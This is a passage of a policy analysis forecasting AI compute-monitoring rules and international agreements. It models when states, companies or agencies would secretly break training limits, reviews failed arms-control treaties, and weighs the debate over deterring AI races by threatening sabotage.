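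The Bristol AI Safety Centre forecast for an international agreement starts from a "risk awareness moment", when policymakers are so worried about extreme AI risks that drastic measures become possible, though not inevitable. In 2023 the forecast gave a 44% chance that US policymakers had already reached that point and, if they hadn't, a 60% chance that such a moment would come by 2026. It relies on the researcher Oliver Guest's estimate that the United States, its allies and China would then need about four years to negotiate an agreement on chips and training. Guest gave a 70% chance that the agreement would come into force within another six months. Setting up oversight would take six to twelve months more.

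If July's break-ins were the risk awareness moment, that schedule gives a date in the second half of 2031. The author first guessed that negotiations would take one or two years, which would bring the date forward to between mid-2028 and the end of 2029. But it isn't clear that the moment has arrived. SB 27's sponsors act as though it has, while Trump was still warning in November that regulation could hamper innovation.

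| Kind of monitoring | Possible start | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on exported chips | End of 2027 | Writing regulations after the defence bill passes |
| Verified compute reports under SB 27 | January 2028 | Passing the bill in 2027 |
| Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act | Mid-2029, if Congress passes it by the end of 2027 | An 18-month delay in the bill |
| Devices added to existing servers, with inspections | 2030 to 2034 | Drafting policy, then developing and fitting devices |
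| US–China agreement on chips and training | Second half of 2031 | Four years of negotiation |
| Tamper-proof chips in major data centres | 2033 to 2038 | Developing the chips and replacing old ones |

The Bristol AI Safety Centre forecast at least a 40% chance that an agreement could take effect while it was still useful. That figure now looks too high. It relied on a review of forecasts whose median date for transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) was 2045. AI agents already do much of the work in OpenAI's research organisation, so there may be much less time. *The closing window for AI governance*, a scenario study by CFG, found that AI development outpaced rule-making, which takes years, in every scenario, whatever AI capabilities it assumed.

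### What happens to the old chips

A mandate for new chips doesn't cover those already in use. If total computing capacity doubles every d months and nobody retires any chips, the share of capacity sold before the mandate falls after t months to

old share = 2^(−t ÷ d)

With a doubling time of nine months, total capacity after two years is 6.3 times what it was when the mandate began, and the chips that predate the mandate provide 2^(−24 ÷ 9), or about 16%, of it. A regulator could report that 84% of the country's computing power came from chips with the new mechanism, while the other 16% would still equal all the capacity that existed at the start.

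The result is fairly sensitive to the assumed growth rate. After two years, the old share would be 6% if capacity doubled every six months and 25% if it doubled every year. The amount of old capacity would be the same in all three cases.

That amount is large enough to matter. If H100s ran as fast as Meta's did, a run the size of Astra's would need about 300,000 of them for 90 days. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had enough chips for five such runs at once. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest run two years later would need about 7.6 million H100s, so old chips would be less useful for keeping up with the frontier. But if better methods cut the compute needed for Astra's abilities tenfold a year, 3,000 old H100s could train a model with the same abilities two years later.

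With total chip capacity doubling every nine months, each year's delay multiplies the capacity of exempt chips by 2.5. If the first chips with the new mechanism went on sale three years from now, the older chips would have 16 times today's total capacity. This is a good reason to begin with customer records, audits and inspections, which can cover old and new chips from the start, and to fit extra devices to the largest existing clusters. It is also a reason to fund the hardware early if governments might want strict verification in the 2030s.

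### Why estimates differ so much

Audited reporting will happen only if several events all occur. The table breaks SB 27's path into four steps. The percentages are illustrative, not measured, and each applies only if the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Hopeful | Middle | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature passes the bill with verified compute reports | 70% | 45% | 30% |
| The governor signs it | 80% | 70% | 50% |
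| It survives the courts and any federal law overriding it | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| The state enforces it with competent verifiers by the end of 2029 | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| All four | 36% | 15% | 4% |

The hopeful and doubtful forecasters differ by at most 40 percentage points on any step, but their final estimates differ ninefold. They could narrow the gap by finding out which step they disagree about most. News about one step can also change a forecast substantially. If the legislature passed the bill intact, the middle estimate would rise from 15% to 34%.

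SB 27 isn't the only route. Suppose that a federal law has a 12% chance of producing audited compute reporting by the end of 2029, and all other routes together have 5%, including an amendment to the Illinois law. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − (0.85 × 0.88 × 0.95) ≈ 29%

The routes aren't independent, since another serious incident would help all of them and strong opposition from the White House would hurt most of them. They are therefore more likely to all fail together, so 25% is a more reasonable figure.

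### A judgement for each strength of rule

The next table gives separate estimates for the end of 2029. The first and fourth rows concern only the United States because the EU already requires developers to report large models and can block their release.

| Outcome by the end of 2029 | Nearest forecast | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting: a US state or federal law requires developers to report training compute | 15% by 2026, from the 2023 workshop | 55% |
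| Audited reporting: serious implementation in a country with frontier developers | None | 25% |
| Technical verification: such a country routinely confirms the size of training runs without trusting developers | 7% for tracking firmware by 2028, from the 2023 workshop | 7% |
| Binding limit: a US authority has legal power to stop a training run or block a release | None | 40% |
| Binding limit: a US cap on training compute is in force | About 7%, if Metaculus's risk is even over time | 8% |
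| Binding limit: the US and China verify a shared limit | 9% before 2029 for any agreement to limit frontier AI | 2% |

The 55% estimate for self-reporting covers several routes, including small amendments to existing laws. Legislators could, with very little effort, require developers to include a compute figure in the documents they file in California, New York or Illinois. The main risk is that Congress overrides state laws without replacing them with a reporting requirement.

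Governments are more likely to adopt a power to stop a training run or a release than to require audited reporting, although the power sounds stricter. All three main federal bills include a power to block releases, California's AB 1 would let the state suspend training, and a minister's emergency power is quick to write into law. Checking compute, by contrast, requires auditors, definitions and access to records. The United States could therefore end up with an official who can stop a dangerous run but has no regular way to learn that one is under way.

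Technical verification is unlikely by 2029, mainly because of the lead times. A government could achieve verification sooner by posting inspectors with their own power meters inside data centres, but that would require a trial in a working data centre and much more political will than is evident in any current bill. The 2% estimate for a verified US–China limit is well below the Metaculus figure because the latter can include agreements with no means of checking compliance.

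The chance of serious implementation is about 10% by the end of 2028, 25% by the end of 2029, and perhaps 40% by the end of 2031. The first figure is low because California's earliest possible start date is January 2028, and regulators would still have to find competent verifiers and deal with lawsuits. The later figures are higher because there would be time for a second attempt if the current bills fail, and for a new president to take office in January 2029. There could also be another incident, which could bring the date forward considerably if it did more damage than July's.

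## What would lead a major actor to subvert the rules?

A monitoring law can fail after it passes if a powerful state, company or government agency evades it. So far, most actors who wanted to escape a compute rule have done so openly. President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, the Commerce Department rescinded its chip diffusion rule, and New York cut the maximum fines in the RAISE Act by 90% before the act took effect. Secret violation is a bigger worry for a future limit on training, especially one shared by the United States and China, because either could gain a lot by ignoring it. No such limit exists yet, so nobody knows how often actors would break one.

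| Actor | Secret violation | Open withdrawal | Weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Trains above an agreed limit | Gives notice and leaves the treaty | Holds out for narrow definitions or few inspections |
| Company | Reports less compute than it used | Leaves a voluntary scheme or a market | Lobbies for high thresholds, long deadlines or a weaker federal law |
| Part of the regulating government | Runs a project the regulator doesn't know about | Revokes an order | Grants waivers, exempts security work or leaves the regulator short of staff |

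A company has little reason to lie about complying with a rule that it can get changed. Baker and colleagues cite a report that technology lobbyists reversed a push for AI regulation in Congress by arguing that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. They also describe the Chinese government retreating from stricter proposals, amid talk in China that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. Nvidia also lobbied successfully against the GAIN AI Act. A state has fewer chances to change a treaty it has signed, so if it comes to dislike the treaty's limit, it may have to choose between cheating and leaving.

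A defence ministry in the regulating government might subvert the rules because it wants the forbidden model for itself or fears that a rival is building one. Unlike most actors, it has legal powers to keep its work secret from the civilian office that is supposed to check it.

### When does breaking a rule pay?

Suppose an actor needs m months to finish a forbidden project, and inspectors have a probability d of discovering it each month. Then

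chance of staying hidden = (1 − d)^m

If d, the chance of detection each month, is 5%, the project has a 54% chance of staying hidden for 12 months and a 29% chance for 24.

Let G be what the actor gains over complying if the project stays hidden to the end, P the penalty if inspectors discover it, and s the chance of staying hidden. On average, the violation is worth s × G − (1 − s) × P. This is positive when

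G ÷ P > (1 − s) ÷ s

The right-hand side is the odds of discovery. For a 12-month project they are 0.46 ÷ 0.54, or about 0.85, so breaking the rule would be worthwhile even if the gain were slightly smaller than the penalty. For a 24-month project, the gain would have to be at least 2.4 times the penalty. The table gives the minimum ratio of gain to penalty for other cases.

| Chance of discovery each month | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
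|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.85 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 2.5 | 11.5 |

Better detection deters more than a heavier penalty. Doubling the penalty doubles the gain an actor would need to make breaking the rules worthwhile, but raising the monthly chance of discovery from 5% to 10% triples the required gain for a 12-month project and increases it almost fivefold for a 24-month one.

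The model makes several strong assumptions. It assumes the chance of discovery is the same every month, but an intelligence agency that has missed a project for a year may be looking in the wrong place. It assumes discovery always brings the penalty and eliminates the gain, but a violator might keep a model it had already trained, and other countries might lack proof or fail to agree on a punishment. It also treats a government or company as a single decision-maker who knows all the numbers and is indifferent to risk.

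Nobody knows the true value of d for a hidden data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that 20.2 million AI chips have been produced and that researchers can trace 15.7 million of them to their corporate owners. It says they could probably trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but the paper doesn't rule it out.

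The penalty is easier to estimate for a company. Suppose that finishing a model early is worth €1 billion to a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. The EU's maximum fine would be €600 million, so the gain would be 1.7 times the penalty. At a 5% monthly chance of discovery, a 12-month violation would pay, but a 24-month one would not. California's fine of $1 million would hardly affect the calculation, though the risk of lawsuits might.

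### What could tip the balance

A government would see the most to gain from cheating if it believed a decisive lead was within reach. If it thought success was worth ten times the penalty, it would cheat whenever its chance of staying hidden was above one in eleven. With a 5% chance of detection each month, its chance of staying hidden remains above that level for almost four years. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of a race to the expectation that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. This expectation is dangerous even if it is wrong. A government that held it might also refuse to join an agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that advance notice of training runs helps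 the country that is behind and weakens the leader's advantage.

Rapid progress in automated AI research would be more likely than anything else to persuade a government that such a lead is possible. But Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, which is a reason to doubt that either side could get far enough ahead.

Suspicion can lead a government to cheat even if it has no wish to dominate anyone. Suppose it thinks there is a probability q that its rival is already cheating, and that it would lose L by falling behind. If its own secret project would prevent that loss, the condition becomes

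(G + q × L) ÷ P > (1 − s) ÷ s

A government whose gain from cheating is half the penalty would normally comply, because 0.5 is less than 0.85. But if falling behind would hurt it as much as the penalty, a 35% suspicion that its rival was cheating would be enough to change its decision, even if the rival was complying. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a long period of uncertainty about AI progress increases the risk of such miscalculations.

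Daley describes how inspections can increase the suspicion they are meant to reduce. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors see, which leaves the other side with doubts. Domestic opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks, and the fear of espionage grows. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors.

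A limit may also have no effect on a developer at first but constrain it later. A developer whose largest run is 2 × 10^26 FLOP is unaffected by a cap of 10^27. If its needs grow fivefold a year, it reaches the cap after one year, and after two it wants to train with five times the permitted amount. Its incentive to break the rule or lobby against it grows even if the law stays the same. Under California's SB 27, the state could adjust the caps every quarter, which might reopen the argument over them each time.

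Better training methods can shorten a forbidden project. Suppose the project would take 24 months on a fixed number of chips. If the compute needed falls threefold over a year, it then takes eight months, and the gain needed to justify it drops from 2.4 times the penalty to 0.5 times. If the compute needed falls tenfold, the project takes about ten weeks, and the gain needed drops to 0.13 times the penalty. Distillation could have a similar effect. The same methods also improve the models that companies can train lawfully, so the gain from cheating may shrink too, though probably not enough to offset the drop in the gain needed.

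This is why some proposals cover research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with research limits, some of them aimed at covert projects. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by about ten years, the two governments deliberately slow the improvement of algorithms. According to a discussion following a companion article, *Additional research for Plan A*, they do this because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. One reader of the scenario worried that if researchers found an extremely efficient algorithm anyway, both governments would know about it and either could use it in secret.

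A security exemption lowers the risks of a secret project for the regulating government's own agencies. If civilian inspectors can't enter military data centres, the monthly chance of discovering a project there might fall from 5% to 0.5%, which would give it an 89% chance of staying hidden for two years. Even if it were discovered, there might be no penalty, since the exemption could make it legal. The EU's AI Act already excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Such exemptions are understandable, because no government wants to show its weapons research to outsiders. But a rival can't tell what is happening at an exempt site, so one government's exemption makes the other more suspicious.

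AI Futures Project tried to estimate how tempting a secret Chinese project would be under the agreement it proposes. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could obtain 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that the United States enforces its side competently. The scenario puts the chance of such a project both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win below 10%, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. If every failure brought the full penalty, victory would have to be worth more than nine times the penalty to justify the risk.

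A commenter on AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might sign an agreement and cheat simply to slow America down. That motive would make an agreement attractive to China even if its own project failed, but it doesn't explain why China would risk the agreement by adding a secret project. The article calls its estimates very uncertain and says that team members had different intuitions about them.

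### Three treaties that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the development of biological weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty while expanding a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in nominally civilian institutes. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a violation, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

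About 175 months passed between the treaty taking effect and Pasechnik's defection. With a 5% chance of discovery each month, a secret would last that long about once in 8,000 attempts. It would have an even chance if the monthly risk of discovery were about 0.4%. The penalty was also weak. Another country could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Suspicion played some part. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later said he had believed the United States was secretly doing the same work, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The treaty also allowed work on defences, which gave forbidden research a plausible cover. The hope of a decisive lead explains less, because the Soviet Union already had an enormous nuclear arsenal. Because violations were hard to detect and the penalty was weak, even a smaller gain was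 worth pursuing.

Daley explains that inspecting for biological weapons remained difficult because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. Large AI clusters are easier to see than fermenters, but telling permitted from forbidden work is similarly difficult.

Japan left its treaty openly. In 1922 it had agreed to limit itself to three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. In 1930, Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted a further treaty limiting smaller warships, despite the naval staff's objections, and a nationalist shot him later that year. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was ending the 1922 treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks on a replacement after failing to win equality.

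The Japanese case is consistent with the idea that a limit becomes harder to accept as a country's ambitions grow. It also shows how one part of a government can turn the rest against an agreement. Leaving was of doubtful benefit to Japan, though, because the limits had also restrained the United States, which could afford to build far more ships. In 1940, Congress authorised expanding the American fleet by about 70%. China would face a similar choice under a shared cap on training. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute might resent a limit, but an unrestricted race would be a greater threat to it.

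North Korea cheated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then left it. In 1992, international inspectors found signs that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. The following year it refused a special inspection, announced that it would leave the treaty, and suspended its withdrawal a day before the three-month notice period ended. In 1994 the United States promised fuel oil and two reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production. That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

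North Korea had much less to gain from secrecy once other countries had discovered its violations, and freezing its reactors no longer brought it any oil. It also cited American threats as a reason for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The accusation that it was pursuing uranium enrichment is the closest parallel in these cases to falling compute needs, because an enrichment plant can be much smaller and less conspicuous than a reactor. The Security Council imposed nuclear sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, 45 months after the withdrawal.

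These cases are evidence that weak detection, suspicion, binding limits and exemptions matter, but none is a good test of whether believing that a decisive lead is within reach matters too. They are also all failures, so they can't show how often countries keep to such treaties.

### Responses short of force

Timing matters more for AI than it did for the Soviet weapons programme. Daley argues that inspectors who discover a forbidden run after the violator has trained and copied the model are too late to give warning. A regime therefore needs evidence during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences agreed in advance. Daley suggests starting with measures such as inspecting more closely or suspending the parties' access to each other's markets.

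Reversible penalties are important because monitoring will produce false alarms. If there is a 1% chance each month that the evidence will wrongly point to a violation, there is a 21% chance of at least one false alarm in two years. More inspections would be a small burden on an innocent country and would often clear up the mistake. The agreement should also say what happens if a country refuses inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or making it a violation in itself.

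Open withdrawal needs a different response. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, about as long as a frontier training run takes. With the same notice period, a country with enough chips could have a new model six months after announcing its withdrawal from an AI agreement. The agreement could require longer notice, as the naval treaty did, and keep inspectors in place until the notice expired. That wouldn't stop a country determined to leave, but it would give the others time to negotiate or prepare.

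Regular reviews could ease the pressure to break a limit that becomes too tight, though they would also give lobbyists a predictable chance to weaken it. For exempt military sites, a government could appoint auditors with security clearance who report total compute to the regulator without describing the work. Their reports should satisfy a domestic legislature more easily than a foreign rival. Companies are the easiest of the three actors to deter, because a domestic regulator can demand records, protect whistleblowers and hold executives personally responsible.

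### Deterring a dash by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a much harsher response in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if the project seems about to give the rival lasting dominance, and they want to use this threat as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, if a state raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would start with covert sabotage and, if that failed, move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres.

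*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the most detailed defence of deterrence through sabotage. It argues that frontier AI is vulnerable because its data centres are large, hot and hard to put underground, its developers' security is poor, and its chip supply is fragile. States would discuss which activities might provoke sabotage, chiefly fully automated AI research. Verification could gradually replace spying as the source of evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites historical examples including the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. It suggests that such a regime may arise by default, but would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and could disrupt them.

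Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, the penalty P in the model is close to zero, and almost any gain justifies trying. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that the essay's author had seen, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued at a slower pace.

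Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether. A determined rival would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow its research. If it pressed on despite repeated warnings, it would reveal its intentions, and other states could justify stronger action. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it largely gives up the claim that the threat alone would deter a determined state.

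The next dispute is over what should trigger an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger. Automation of AI research is gradual, and MIRI expects states to advance in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. OpenAI's agents, for example, already do much of its research work but still need human help with many longer tasks, so a foreign intelligence agency would struggle to tell when the company had fully automated its research.

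AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the related point that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line but has to threaten sabotage to get them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work even if the line is vague. They point out that American generals have never said how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. They also cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it could take only days or weeks.

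The most serious objection is that a threat meant to prevent conflict could start one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race because deterrence slows both sides down, but warns that it would become dangerously unstable if projects grew so well protected that only missile strikes could stop them. Accidents would also be harder to explain. If two governments were openly threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would look much more like an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence itself and that agreed stages of escalation would reduce it. They are right that the danger would exist without their proposal. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* recognises this by treating the argument partly as a forecast of what great powers will do. But a government that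 publicly commits to sabotage would also find it politically harder to wait for better evidence.

Other researchers would reduce the incentive to strike. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also emphasise resilience, because a country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to panic about one. MIRI keeps the idea of deterrence but would set the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Monitors can count chips more easily than they can judge how automated a laboratory has become. However, states would give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

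### Can strict rules raise the risk?

Some opponents of strict compute controls accept that AI could be catastrophic but also fear the controls. dsj, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI could make authoritarian rule permanent, and that draconian control over the resources AI needs could help bring that about, particularly when democracy is already weakening. A government that decided who could use large numbers of chips would hold power over much of the economy. The comparison with uranium is only partly reassuring, because inspectors can control uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it produces, while checking what AI chips are doing may mean watching their users.

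Scher and colleagues think their proposed ban would carry less risk of authoritarian rule than the current path. Their judgement depends on how likely superintelligence is to escape human control, and on how much power governments and companies would gain from AI without a ban. The risk of authoritarian rule is a much stronger objection to a worldwide ban enforced by resident inspectors than to an audit of a few companies' chip-hours.

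A strict limit can also increase the reward for cheating. If everyone else has to stay below 10^24 FLOP, a secret run of 10^26 uses a hundred times the legal maximum. Under a cap of 10^27, the same run would be legal and give no special advantage. The stricter rule therefore needs better detection, a heavier penalty or both, and a more intrusive government to enforce it. If a government enforces the rule by force, an attack on a suspected data centre could start a war over a mistake.

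Rules that hold for years and then collapse might leave the world worse off than before. The AI 2040 plan restricts dangerous research but lets companies keep building data centres, which they could quickly redirect to that research if the agreement broke down. *Additional research for Plan A* reports a criticism from Tom Davidson, who calls this extra computing capacity "dry tinder". If capacity doubled every nine months, it would be about a hundred times larger after five years. The article suggests limiting compute itself instead, which would also be easier to enforce. But that would deprive businesses and scientists of chips they could have used safely, and would give chipmakers and cloud companies a much stronger reason to lobby against the agreement from the start.
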